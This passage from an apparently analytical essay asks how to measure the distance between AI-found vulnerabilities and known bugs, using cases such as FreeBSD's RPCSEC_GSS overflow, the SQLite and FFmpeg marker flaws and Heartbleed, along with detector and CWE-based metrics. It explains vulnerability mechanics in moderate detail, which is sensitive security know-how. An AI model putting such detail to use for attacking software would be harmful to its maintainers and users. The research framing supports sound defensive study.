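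The argument is sound about remembering the particular bug, but only if "not previously known" also excludes old bugs that have come back. A bug can be a zero-day even if its description has been public for years. For example, a model trained on WebKit's history could have encountered the original fix and test for the reintroduced WebKit bug.

The larger gap is that, if *K* is the training data, *D*(*K*, *f*) can be small even when *f* is not in *K*. A model may have learned about a nearly identical bug elsewhere and applied that knowledge to new code. This is transfer rather than recall, and whether it makes a discovery less genuine depends on what "genuine" means. Human researchers do the same thing in variant analysis, which is an accepted practice. But someone who wants to predict how a model will perform on unfamiliar software needs to know how often its discoveries depended on familiar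 precedents.

### FreeBSD and MIT Kerberos

Carlini and colleagues use CVE-2026-4747, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system, as one illustration of the model's ability. A closely related bug had been public since 2007. The FreeBSD bug was in code that checks the identity of computers requesting access to shared files. The code copied identity data from an incoming message into a fixed-size area of memory without checking that the data would fit.

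MIT (2007) described a flaw of the same kind, CVE-2007-3999, in its own Kerberos software. Both programs implement a security standard called RPCSEC_GSS, and the details match closely:

| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Memory area | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes |
| Largest input that earlier code accepted | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
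| Published repair | Check that the data will fit | Check that the data will fit |

Even the faulty line is the same, character for character, in the Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) and in the report that Anthropic sent to FreeBSD, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*. Anthropic's report traces the FreeBSD flaw to November 2008, fourteen months after MIT published its fix. The identical line and variable name suggest that the two pieces of code have a common origin, but neither organization's account establishes how they are related.

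MIT's repair could not have fixed FreeBSD's separate copy, so the two are different bugs by the fix test. But the same check, with minor changes, would have worked in both places. MIT also had to revise its patch after a day, because the initial version still allowed a 32-byte overflow. The function writes a 32-byte header before it copies the data, so the patch's author had probably forgotten to count the header. FreeBSD's developers could have learned about both the flaw and the mistake in its repair before they added their own version. Neither FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), which describes the eventual fix, nor Anthropic's report mentions the Kerberos bug.

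The model, Claude Mythos Preview, had no designated seed. The team essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and also asked for working attacks in order to rank the results by severity. The model ran without internet access, so it could not have looked up the old advisory. The bug it found had no precedent in its prompt but was almost a copy of one in the public CVEs.

The similarity between the two bugs makes it plausible that the model used what it might have known about the Kerberos bug, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The advisory had been public for more than eighteen years and could easily have been in the training data. But a missing length check is one of the most familiar mistakes in C, the language of both programs, and a capable model might recognize one without remembering any particular example. The similarity doesn't make the discovery trivial, because people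 had left the flaw in FreeBSD for 17 years despite the precedent, and the model had to find the relevant function among the hundreds of files it scanned. When reporting the flaw, Carlini admitted to some unease because "this feels like something that would have been caught".

### Looking for transfer

Experiments that test for memorization do not settle how much models transfer from known bugs. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) used altered versions of the tests to measure how much better eight open-source code models performed on material they had probably seen than on new inputs. The advantage was unexpectedly low on CVEFixes, a widely used collection of real vulnerability fixes, which suggests that the models were generalizing rather than reciting stored answers. But a model that had learned a pattern from one bug and could recognize it in altered code would also show a low advantage, so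 the result is compatible with a great deal of transfer.

Testing on recent bugs has the same limitation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tested GPT-4 on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 to guard against answers leaking into its training data. With additional training and a few examples in the prompt, the model scored 0.78 out of 1 at identifying vulnerable functions, and the paper concluded that it was not merely memorizing. A recent date makes it less likely that a model has seen a particular bug, but new vulnerabilities are often variants of older ones, as Project Zero's counts show.

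In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that language models perform best on inputs similar to their training data, such as the Linux kernel and major browsers. His claim is about familiar software more than familiar bugs, but the two are hard to separate because popular projects also have the most thoroughly documented vulnerabilities. A better test of transfer from known bugs would compare bugs of similar difficulty in equally familiar software, some that closely resemble publicly known bugs and some that don't. If models found the ones with close matches much more often, that would be good evidence that the known bugs had helped.

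Researchers would have to run such a test before the bugs became public, or use models whose training had ended by then. The 95 vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench were new when AI systems first found them, and six of the ten model families tested rediscovered at least 50 of them in one of the benchmark's settings. The vulnerabilities are now public, so a model trained on their descriptions could find them from memory.

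## Code distance: location, copying and structural similarity

Code distance has two parts, location and similarity to the seed's code, and either can be small while the other is large. The flaws in MIT Kerberos and FreeBSD, for example, were in separate projects with separate maintainers, but the faulty line was the same character for character. Calling the FreeBSD flaw "a bug in a different codebase" would be correct, but most people would then picture unfamiliar code.

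### Location

Five levels of location cover most cases:

| Level | Example, compared with the flaw in `read_block` |
|---|---|
| Same function | The next-door bug, a few lines further down |
| Same file | A flaw in another function of the file that contains `read_block` |
| Same module | The copied-function bug, in a second file of the image-reading code |
| Same project | A flaw in the image program's printing code |
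| Other project | The unrelated-program bug in the audio player |

These levels are less objective than they look, because developers draw some of the boundaries for their own convenience. SQLite's developers merge the library's source files into one large file for distribution, so whether two bugs are in the same file depends on which form of the source code someone downloads. "Module" is even vaguer, because projects divide their code in different ways.

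A bug can also have more than one location. The two ksmbd bugs free the user object in different functions, one for logging in and one for logging off. But both can later use the freed object in the same function, `smb2_sess_setup`, according to the security company SentinelOne for the login bug and NVD for the logoff bug. The two bugs are therefore in the same function if we measure where the damage occurs, but only in the same file if we measure where the mistake is. The code that the fix changes is usually the better location to measure, because it is closer to the root cause and anyone can look it up in the published patch.

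Being in the same project is, by itself, weak evidence that a bug is close to its seed. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in server-side JavaScript (Node.js) packages, counted new advisories for a weakness class (CWE) that the same package had already patched. These made up at most 10% of advisories in each year through 2024, but 45% in 2026 (125 of 278). One package, openclaw, accounted for 50 of the 125, but the share was still 34% without it. The benchmark matches advisories only by package and CWE class, so they may concern quite different code. A cluster of them could also just mean that somebody audited a package thoroughly and reported everything at once.

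Finer levels are more informative. In *Recurring Vulnerability Detection*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the patches for 2,088 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and ran five detectors over sampled releases of 600 popular projects. Experts then checked the results and traced the flaws through neighboring releases, which produced a collection of 4,569 recurring vulnerabilities. In 36 of them, the code did a different job from the original and shared only the logic of the mistake. Of the 15 that were in the same project as the original, seven were in the same file and eight were in another file in the same folder, although the detectors had searched the whole project. The sample is small, and these detectors look for similar code, so they may have missed distant flaws that didn't resemble the original closely enough.

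### The four types of clone

A clone is a piece of code that duplicates or closely resembles another. Software researchers commonly sort clones into four types:

| Type | What may differ | A clone of `read_block` |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exact copy | Layout and comments | The same text with different indentation |
| 2, renamed copy | Also names, data types and fixed values | A copy called `read_frame`, with its variables renamed |
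| 3, edited copy | Also some statements, which someone has added, removed or changed | A copy that also records each block's length in a log |
| 4, same behavior | Everything except the behavior | A loop that copies one byte at a time instead of using a single copy command |

The clone types form an ordered scale, but the steps are very uneven. Type 3 includes both a function with one extra line and a function that has been half rewritten. Researchers have not agreed on how much text two functions must share to count as Type 3, so people can grade the same pair differently. Type 4 depends on behavior instead of text, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same.

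In Cao and colleagues' data, how closely a recurrence resembles the original seems largely independent of whether it is in the same project. Of the 3,977 recurrences in the original's own project, typically in another release, 28% were exact copies, 9% were renamed copies and 63% differed in other ways. Of the 592 recurrences in other projects, the shares were 26%, 11% and 63%. The team used only three types, so the last includes every difference beyond renaming. Independently written code is probably underrepresented because of how the team found its cases.

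### Hashes and signatures

Detectors of recurring vulnerabilities define code similarity in terms a program can check. The best-known detectors predate capable language models, but their measures are still in use.

ReDeBug (2012) and VUDDY (2017) rely on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from text, and any change to the text almost certainly produces a different hash. A computer can compare millions of hashes quickly, but each comparison shows only whether two hashes match. Both tools therefore normalize the code first by removing differences that don't matter, such as spacing and comments.

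ReDeBug splits the old code around each change in a patch into short, overlapping runs of lines and searches for the same runs elsewhere. VUDDY replaces variable names and similar details with placeholders, then hashes whole functions. If a developer copies `read_block` and renames its variables, VUDDY still finds the copy because the placeholders are the same. If the developer also adds a line that logs the block's length, the hash changes and VUDDY misses the copy. ReDeBug can still find it if the new line is far enough from the code that the patch changed.

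MVP (2020) collects the statements that the patch changed, along with those that affect them or depend on them, and ignores the rest of the function. From these it builds one signature for the vulnerability and another for the patch. It classifies a function as vulnerable if the function matches the vulnerability signature but not the patch signature. The second condition is meant to exclude code that has already been fixed.

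*Tracer* (Kang, Son and Heo, 2022) relies even less on the code's text and compares how data flows through a program. It follows data from an untrusted source, such as a file, to a sensitive operation, such as a request for memory, and counts the operations on that path. One example is a 2009 flaw in gimp, an image editor. The program reads numbers from a file, multiplies them and requests that much memory. If the product is too large for its variable, the program reserves too little memory. libXcursor, which loads images for mouse pointers, had the same kind of flaw in code with a completely different structure.

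The counts for the two flaws are nearly the same:

| | File read | Bitwise "or" | Shift | Multiply | Add | Subtract | Divide | Memory request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gimp | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| libXcursor | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tracer compares such lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the counts are in the same proportions and 0 when the lists have no operation in common. The products of each pair of counts add up to 25. This sum is divided by the lengths of the two lists, √27 and √25, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The similarity is therefore 25 / (√27 × √25) ≈ 0.96.

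Tracer's final score for a suspected flaw is the flaw's highest similarity to any signature in the tool's collection, which is equivalent to its distance from the nearest known bug in that collection. Most of the signatures came from artificial test programs, and a few came from online tutorials on secure programming. Kang and colleagues ran Tracer on 273 packages from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 112 new vulnerabilities, only 10 of which the other tools they tested could find.

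The scores are less reliable as distances. A flaw in the document viewer gv scored a perfect 1.0 against one of the tutorial examples, although the tutorial program is only eleven lines long and has a different purpose. Both programs copy text from a user's settings into a memory area that may be too small. But a real flaw in the disk-management tool mdadm scored only 0.16 against its closest signature.

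### Jaccard similarity and the patched copy

Some detectors use a simpler graded measure, Jaccard similarity, which compares two sets by what they share. For code, the sets usually contain tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of a program, such as names, numbers and symbols. If *A* and *B* are the sets of distinct tokens in two functions, then

*J*(*A*, *B*) = number of tokens in both / number of tokens in either

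Suppose one function has 40 distinct tokens, another has 44, and they share 28. Together they have 40 + 44 − 28 = 56 distinct tokens, so their similarity is 28/56 = 0.50. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

A vulnerable function and its repaired copy can score as nearly identical. For example, a patch might fix a bug by changing one comparison from "less than or equal to" to "less than". If each version has 40 distinct tokens and they share 39, their similarity is 39/41 ≈ 0.95. If the function with a score of 0.50 contains the same bug, the measure ranks the harmless repaired copy far above it.

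Jaccard similarity also ignores order. If the maintainers of the image program had put a length check in `read_block` after the copying step instead of before it, the function would have the same tokens as a correctly repaired version and score 1.0 against it, but it would still be vulnerable. FIRE, a 2024 detector, therefore uses Jaccard similarity only to discard unpromising functions. It then searches the remaining functions for the exact statements that the patch changed and compares how data flows through those functions.

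Detectors often flag code that resembles a vulnerability but has already been patched. In their work on recurring vulnerabilities, Zheng and colleagues compared their system with FVF, a filter designed to remove such code from detectors' results. FVF checks a function's change history to see whether developers have already fixed it. In tests on four detectors, including ReDeBug, VUDDY and MVP, it removed 65.1% of the false alarms as already fixed, without removing any real vulnerabilities. MVP itself checks for the patch, so looking for the patch's text isn't always enough.

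### Detecting edited copies

Cao and colleagues also tested the five detectors on each type of clone. The F1 scores below combine the share of reports that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found. A perfect detector would score 1.

| Detector | Exact copies | Renamed copies | All other recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| VUDDY | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| V1SCAN | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MOVERY | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
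| FIRE | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| MVP | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Every detector did worse on edited code than on exact copies. VUDDY was the best on exact copies, but it found none of the 1,421 edited recurrences whose patches had changed a single function, because any edit beyond renaming changes a function's hash. It found 817 of the 1,473 edited recurrences whose patches had changed several functions, since one unaltered function was enough for a match.

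Code also changes a lot within a single project. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, asked which past releases of nine C and C++ projects contained each of 1,128 known vulnerabilities. VUDDY was right 94% of the time when it reported that a release was vulnerable, but it found only a third of the vulnerable releases. ReDeBug was right 90% of the time and found 61%. Four newer tools required a release to contain the lines that the patch had deleted. This requirement alone made them miss more than half of the vulnerabilities that had such lines, because developers had often reworded the lines between releases.

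A match from a strict detector is good evidence that two pieces of code are close, at least within a project, but the lack of a match is poor evidence that they are far apart. VUDDY, for example, can miss a copy with one extra line, so anyone who reports that a detector found no similar code should name the detector.

### Grading the SQLite and ksmbd pairs

The seed commit in the SQLite case changed functions that plan queries. The flaw was in `seriesBestIndex`, which is in `shell.c`, the source file for SQLite's command-line program, according to the crash report. The `generate_series` feature is on by default only in that program, not in the SQLite library, according to a copy of the bug report at Vulners, a vulnerability database. The query-planning functions and `seriesBestIndex` are therefore in different modules of the same project, even though one calls the other.

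The planning functions and `seriesBestIndex` are not very similar. Both work with the same data structure, a list of conditions in a query, but they do different jobs, so they aren't clones of any type. Here again the code most similar to the vulnerable function was harmless. It was an older version of the same function, without the flaw, that Google Project Zero found in one of SQLite's fuzzing programs.

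The ksmbd bugs are closer in location, since they are in different functions of the same file. Their structural similarity depends on which version of the login code we compare. The first login patch, described in Red Hat's *Bug 2367536 (CVE-2025-37924)* (2025), cleared the reference to the user object, as the vulnerable logoff code already did. The logoff code therefore looked more like the patched login code than like the unpatched version.

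This could easily mislead a detector. Under MVP's rule, clearing the reference would be part of the patch's signature, so the tool would probably treat the logoff code as already repaired. The rule assumes that the seed's patch is sufficient wherever it appears, which was not true of this patch.

### Where code distance works and where it fails

The main advantages of code distance are that it is quick to compute and repeatable. Zheng and colleagues' system uses AI agents to confirm and repair vulnerabilities, but it first runs ReDeBug and a hash-based method because they can scan large projects quickly. The team set loose thresholds so that these tools would miss little, and the agents then examine the surrounding code and reject false alarms. Repeatability is equally useful because it helps people check claims. Two people who run the same tool with the same settings on the same two functions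 should get the same result, whatever they think of the bugs.

Structural similarity depends on which code is compared. A flaw in gimp had a close relative in sam2p, another image tool, and the vulnerable steps in the two programs are nearly identical. But the function that reads the image has 382 lines in gimp and 151 in sam2p, with many differences outside those steps. Comparing whole functions makes the bugs look moderately far apart, while comparing only the vulnerable steps makes them look almost the same. Large patches cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues examined 50 patches that changed several files and found that 20 included changes unrelated to the vulnerability, compared with 7 of 50 patches confined to a single file. A measure that treats the whole patch as the seed would include these unrelated changes.

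Comparing text fails most obviously when code has been rewritten. Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* (2022) describes a search that started from a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP stored a string's 64-bit length in a 32-bit variable that could also hold negative values. The search led to an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a separate project with a different purpose. Comparing text would have been a poor way to find the second flaw from the first. It is even less useful across programming languages, yet *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a study of public vulnerability fixes, found the same weakness classes recurring in different languages through similar operations.

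Some mistakes also have no text to compare. The flaw in `read_block` was a missing check, and the repair only added code. In Chen and colleagues' collection, 21% of patches only added lines, and the detectors that match code did worse on them. Design errors are even harder to compare. If the designers of a network service forgot to require authentication before users delete files, every function might implement the design correctly. No single function would contain the flaw, and two services with this mistake could have entirely different code.

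Finally, the cause can be one line in a distant file. Suppose `read_block` did check each block's length, but against a limit called `MAX_BLOCK` that another file sets to 256. A developer raises the limit to 512 and forgets to enlarge the memory area. The text of `read_block` does not change, so the distance between its old and new versions is zero, but only the new version is vulnerable. Cao and colleagues excluded 27 of their original 2,115 vulnerabilities because the patches changed only global declarations, configuration files or files in other languages. Most of the detectors they tested compare only the functions that a patch changed, and in these cases there were none to compare.

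## Root-cause distance: how different the underlying mistakes are

Root-cause distance does not depend on what the surrounding code looks like, but it does depend on how the mistake is described, and no single description is correct. The more detail the descriptions include, the fewer bugs share a cause, ranging from any two bugs at the most abstract level to almost none at the most detailed. People therefore have to agree on a level of detail before a root-cause distance means much.

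### Two flaws involving −1

The SQLite flaw arose because a function treated −1, the marker for a row identifier, as an ordinary column number. Claude Mythos Preview later found what sounds like a very similar flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library.

Carlini and colleagues explain how the FFmpeg flaw works. The H.264 video format divides each frame into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It checks this in a table with a slice number for every block position. FFmpeg first fills the table with −1 to mark positions that haven't been assigned to a slice yet. The entries are 16-bit numbers that can't be negative, so −1 is stored as 65535.

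The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so the difference in size is normally harmless. But if a frame contains 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65535, the same as the marker. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as a neighbor in the same slice and writes out of bounds.

Whether these two flaws have the same cause depends on the description:

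| Level | SQLite | FFmpeg | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most general | The code mishandles an unusual value | The code mishandles an unusual value | Yes, and so do countless other bugs |
| Intermediate | The code treats a marker as ordinary data | The code treats a marker as ordinary data | Yes |
| More specific | The marker is outside the range of real column numbers, but one function doesn't check for it | The marker is inside the range of possible slice numbers, so the code can't tell them apart | No |

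At the third level, the flaws have nothing useful in common, and neither repair would work for the other. In SQLite, the function has to handle −1 separately. The same kind of check would fail in FFmpeg, because 65535 can be either the marker or a real slice. A different 16-bit marker would conflict with another slice, so developers would have to limit the number of slices or make the table's entries larger.

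The intermediate description is still useful. Someone who had just studied the SQLite flaw could reasonably look for other programs that confuse markers with data, and might well find FFmpeg. The third level is better for a maintainer who wants to know whether an existing fix will carry over. Trail of Bits's search procedure, which loosens a pattern one element at a time, covers much the same range of descriptions.

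A single bug can also have several plausible causes. Carlini and colleagues trace the underlying FFmpeg bug, the use of −1 as a marker, to the commit that introduced H.264 support in 2003. But they say it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganized the code. One analyst could reasonably blame the original marker and another the 2010 change, so they would compare different mistakes with the SQLite flaw.

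The narrowest description that fits both bugs is an unreliable measure of their distance, because it's easy to tailor a description to the pair. This measure treats two bugs as close if few other known bugs fit the description. "An out-of-bounds write in a C program that uses −1 as a marker" fits both flaws and excludes most others, but it leaves out the difference that matters for the repair. Fixing the vocabulary before seeing the pair at least prevents this tailoring.

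### Counting steps in the CWE hierarchy

MITRE's CWE list is the obvious fixed vocabulary for root causes. It is a hierarchy with specific classes below general ones, so the simplest distance between two classes is path length, the number of steps between them in the hierarchy.

In the PHP bug discussed earlier, PHP stored a 64-bit length in a 32-bit variable, which fits CWE-681, "Incorrect Conversion between Numeric Types". RyeLv described the second win32k bug as object type confusion, which fits CWE-843, "Access of Resource Using Incompatible Type". In version 5.0 of MITRE's list, both classes are children of *CWE-704*, "Incorrect Type Conversion or Cast". The path between them goes up from CWE-681 to CWE-704 and down to CWE-843, so its length is 2.

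Path length ignores whether the shared parent is a very broad class or a fairly specific one. Wu-Palmer similarity, a formula from research on word meanings, takes this into account:

similarity = 2 × depth of the nearest common ancestor / sum of the depths of the two classes

MITRE publishes several arrangements of the list, called views. In View-1003, a simplified view for labeling published vulnerabilities, CWE-704 is directly below the top. If the top has depth 1, CWE-704 has depth 2 and its two children have depth 3, so their similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.67.

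This figure depends on conventions unrelated to the bugs. If the top has depth 0 instead of 1, the similarity falls to 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. In View-1000, the complete hierarchy, CWE-704 is below another class, "Non-Equivalent Data Transformation", so every entry in the calculation is at least one level deeper. With the top at depth 1, the similarity then rises to at least 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The path length is 2 in all three calculations.

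The steps are also unequal. CWE-704 and its parent in View-1000 are both at the Class level of detail, so moving between them doesn't change the level. Another step leads from CWE-704 straight to a Variant, skipping the Base level. Analysts also have to leave out CWE's categories, which group related entries but are not part of the hierarchy, as *SEEK* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, points out. Treating a category such as "Characters and Strings" as a step would create shortcuts between otherwise distant classes.

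Coarse labels introduce a more serious error. Suppose a labeler knows that the PHP flaw involves a faulty conversion but doesn't look closely enough to choose CWE-681, and uses the parent class instead. In View-1003, with the top at depth 1, the results are:

| Label for the PHP flaw | Label for the win32k flaw | Path length | Wu-Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-681 | CWE-843 | 2 | 0.67 |
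| CWE-704 | CWE-843 | 1 | 0.80 |
| CWE-704 | CWE-704 | 0 | 1.00 |

The less information the labeler provides, the closer the bugs seem. MITRE advises labelers to check whether one of CWE-704's children fits better, but a distance calculated from existing records uses whatever labels people chose.

Specific labels can still refer to different parts of a flaw. The National Vulnerability Database files CVE-2018-5907 under integer overflow. Bojanova (2024) criticizes this label in *Bugs Framework (BF)*, a NIST publication, arguing that the overflow was only the middle of three steps, which began when the program failed to validate its input and ended with access outside a memory buffer. Each step has its own CWE class, so an analyst comparing this flaw with another could get three different distances, depending on which of the three defensible labels they used.

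The two flaws involving −1 have the same problem. Both end with a write outside the intended memory, so someone labeling by result could file both under "Out-of-bounds Write", at distance zero. Labeling by cause is harder. The FFmpeg flaw involves a 32-bit counter and a 16-bit table, but it doesn't match MITRE's examples of "Numeric Truncation Error", in which a number is too large for a smaller variable. Slice number 65535 fits into 16 bits exactly, and the flaw arises because the marker has the same value.

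Finally, MITRE revises the hierarchy, and a new link can shorten the path between two classes. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software* (2020) combined the relationships from three views, partly because View-1003 formed such a perfect tree that some relationships were probably missing. MITRE has updated the relationships of CWE-704 fifteen times since 2008, most recently for version 5.0 in October 2026, though some updates may have changed only its membership in groupings. Version 5.0 also changed how the list represents relationships in general, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

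CWE distance is quick to calculate and may be good enough for sorting thousands of records into rough groups. For a single pair of bugs, the choice of labels can easily affect the distance more than the difference between the mistakes does. Anyone who reports such a distance should give the two labels, the CWE view and the CWE version.

### Writing a bug as a chain

Bojanova's own solution, the Bugs Framework, describes a vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses instead of assigning it one class. Each link has the form

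⟨cause, operation⟩ → consequence

The first cause is usually a bug, which in this framework means a defect in the operation itself, such as a missing check. The operation produces a faulty result, such as a wrong size, and this becomes the cause in the next link. The last link produces the final error, which an attacker can exploit. Fixing the original bug removes the vulnerability, while fixing a later link only mitigates it.

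Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, is one of Bojanova's examples. A message to a server included a number that gave its length, and OpenSSL didn't compare this number with the actual length before copying the contents into a reply. The main chain has three links:

1. ⟨missing code, verify⟩ → inconsistent value
2. ⟨wrong size, reposition⟩ → pointer past the end of the data
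3. ⟨pointer past the end, read⟩ → reading beyond the buffer

A second, very short chain explains why the flaw was so damaging. Programs had not cleared old data from the adjacent memory, so the server could reveal passwords and private keys. The National Vulnerability Database's label, "Out-of-bounds Read", covers only the last link of the main chain.

The invented flaw in `read_block` has almost the same chain. The function fails to check a length, moves past the end of a memory area, and then writes there instead of reading. BadAlloc, a pattern that Bojanova finds in more than 25 CVEs, has a longer chain. It affects code that reserves memory for other parts of a program. The three chains line up as follows:

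| Operation | `read_block` | Heartbleed | BadAlloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | No check of the length | No check of the length | Missing or faulty check of the requested size |
| Calculate | – | – | Result wraps around to a much smaller number |
| Allocate | – | – | Program reserves too little memory |
| Reposition | Pointer passes the end | Pointer passes the end | Pointer passes the end |
| Final access | Write | Read | Write |

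The chains make the similarities and differences explicit, which a single label can't do, but turning them into a distance is harder. Counting the links that have to change would put Heartbleed one link from `read_block` and BadAlloc two, but it would mix root-cause distance with exploitation distance. Heartbleed differs from `read_block` only in the final access, which has more to do with what an attacker gains than with the programmer's mistake.

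Comparing only the first links avoids this, but all three flaws begin with a missing or faulty check, so they would be at distance zero from one another and from many other vulnerabilities. The framework provides more details for each link, such as whether the operation runs in the kernel, but analysts would still have to decide which details count as part of the cause.

Whether the flaws in SQLite and FFmpeg begin with the same kind of mistake depends on how the FFmpeg bug is defined. SQLite's chain starts with a missing check on the column number. FFmpeg's chain could also start with a missing check, if the bug is that nothing limits the number of slices, or it could start with the declaration of the table, if the bug is that the entries are too small. Bojanova counts an unsuitable data type as a possible cause in a similar example.

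The framework has advantages over CWE. No two of its weakness classes share an operation, so analysts can't file the same operation in two places. They also have to write down where they think the chain begins, which makes disagreements visible. Bojanova describes how to find the beginning: analysts work backward from the failure until they reach an operation that is itself defective. This takes much more effort than choosing a label, because they have to read the code to rule out alternative chains.

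Two vulnerabilities with the same chain can still be separate bugs. The BadAlloc flaws were in many products, and fixing one product would not fix the others. Bojanova also lists pairs of CVEs that refer to the same bug. Distinguishing these cases requires a fix test, which checks whether fixing one vulnerability also fixes the other.

### Descriptions that transfer between programs

Researchers can write a new description for each seed, specific enough to guide a search but general enough to fit other programs, instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents INFRASCOPE, a system built on this idea, and applies it to software for training and running AI models and for building agents. These projects often do similar jobs with very different code.

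Dong and colleagues define a variant as a bug that has the same types of source and sink as the seed, where the source is the point at which an attacker's data enters the program and the sink is the dangerous operation it reaches. The path between them must also preserve the conditions that trigger the seed, but implementation details can differ. They intend such a description to be "narrower than a CWE class" but less tied to one project than a code signature.

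INFRASCOPE's main example starts from a flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting AI models. Users can give the tool the location of an adapter, a file that modifies a model, and the tool loads it in a way that can run harmful code hidden inside. INFRASCOPE found the same problem in another tool, ms-swift. LLaMA-Factory passes the file's location through ordinary function calls, whereas ms-swift puts it in a command that starts another program. A search that only followed function calls could not trace the location past that command. The two flaws are close in root cause even though the connecting code is different.

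INFRASCOPE divides the work among three AI agents. The first writes a description of the seed, including its trigger, the missing safeguard and the trust boundary the data crosses. It also sorts the target program into modules by function. The second inspects the modules, starting with those that do the same job as the affected part of the seed's program. The third checks each suspected flaw, running a test where practical.

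Dong and colleagues tested the system with eight seeds and 20 target repositories, and compared it with two other tools. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received each seed's vulnerability type and the chain of calls from source to sink. Vulnhalla used code queries for each seed's general family, then filtered the results with a language model. People labeled all the reports, and the tools together found 69 real vulnerabilities.

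| Tool | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Share of reports that were real | Missed out of 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFRASCOPE | 31 | 24 | 77% | 45 |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39% | 44 |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38% | 59 |

INFRASCOPE produced far fewer false alarms than Claude Code while finding almost as many real flaws. The narrow descriptions probably helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of INFRASCOPE's own verification stage. The narrow descriptions also led the system to miss some flaws. Dong and colleagues attribute many of the misses to how closely the system followed the seed, and others to the limit of three rounds of inspection per repository.

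For the 77% figure, labelers decided whether each report described a potential vulnerability. The figure doesn't measure how close the found bugs were to their seeds, because a real vulnerability could be only distantly related to the seed that prompted the search.

INFRASCOPE's 24 real findings have 32 attributions to seeds, because one finding can match several. The LLaMA-Factory flaw accounts for 12 of these, and one of the eight seeds has none. Some seed descriptions were evidently broad enough to overlap, so some findings can reasonably be traced to more than one seed. Counting variants per seed would count those bugs more than once.

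A further experiment shows how far a description can stretch. Dong and colleagues gave INFRASCOPE one seed from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, and searched the rest of the same program. The seed was a mismatch between a command that OpenClaw checked against a list of approved commands and what the system actually ran. They report three related findings:

- another way around the approval of commands
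- incomplete checks on who could use a voice channel
- an Android component that accepted instructions from untrusted web pages

The first finding is clearly close to the seed. All three fit a description such as "the program trusts something it hasn't properly checked", but so do many other security flaws. The third finding came only after the researchers manually corrected the system's classification of a module. It may be valuable, but calling it a variant of the seed requires a much more abstract idea of the cause than the first finding does.

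### Similarity scores need calibration

Written descriptions can be compared automatically with embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The similarity between two lists is usually a number that approaches 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. Root-cause distance lacks a graded number that doesn't depend on a hierarchy, and embedding similarity seems to provide one.

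Dong and colleagues report scores between 0.81 and 0.95 for their eight seeds. Each score compares INFRASCOPE's description of a seed with a human-written description of the same seed, rather than comparing a seed with a found bug. The true root-cause distance is therefore zero in every case, and the scores measure how well the system summarized a known flaw.

The researchers also compared the README files, or introductory pages, of seven tools for training AI models. The median score between two tools was 0.88, and the highest was 0.94. Three of the eight pairs of descriptions of the same vulnerability scored below 0.88. The two kinds of text are too different for their scores to be compared directly, but the results show that a score of 0.88 can indicate two projects in the same field in one setting and the same bug in another.

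Low scores can be just as misleading. When Dong and colleagues compared summaries of whole repositories, the summaries of a library for connecting language models to data and a robot simulator had a similarity score of 0.60. If texts about unrelated software rarely score much lower than that, most of the scale from 0 to 1 is unused, and a score of 0.60 does not mean two things are 60% alike.

A raw score therefore needs calibration against pairs whose relationship people have already judged. The calibration set could include two independent descriptions of one bug, descriptions of close variants, and descriptions of bugs that share only a broad class. A new score would then have a meaning, such as "higher than nine in ten pairs of unrelated bugs". The descriptions would all have to follow the same instructions, because length and style can also affect the score. Dong and colleagues think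 their scores fell short of 1 mainly because the system wrote more concisely than people did.

Calibration doesn't remove the abstraction problem, because the distance between embeddings still depends on the level of detail the writers chose. If someone describes the SQLite and FFmpeg flaws as markers treated as data, their embeddings will probably be close. If the descriptions focus on a missing check and an undersized table, the embeddings will be farther apart.

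### Deciding what counts as one cause

To group a large collection of bugs, researchers must choose how generally to describe the underlying mistakes. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies mistakes that recur throughout the Linux kernel. Its system, BUGSTONE, uses a language model to write a general rule from the fix for one bug. A program then lists every place where the rule might apply, and the model judges each one.

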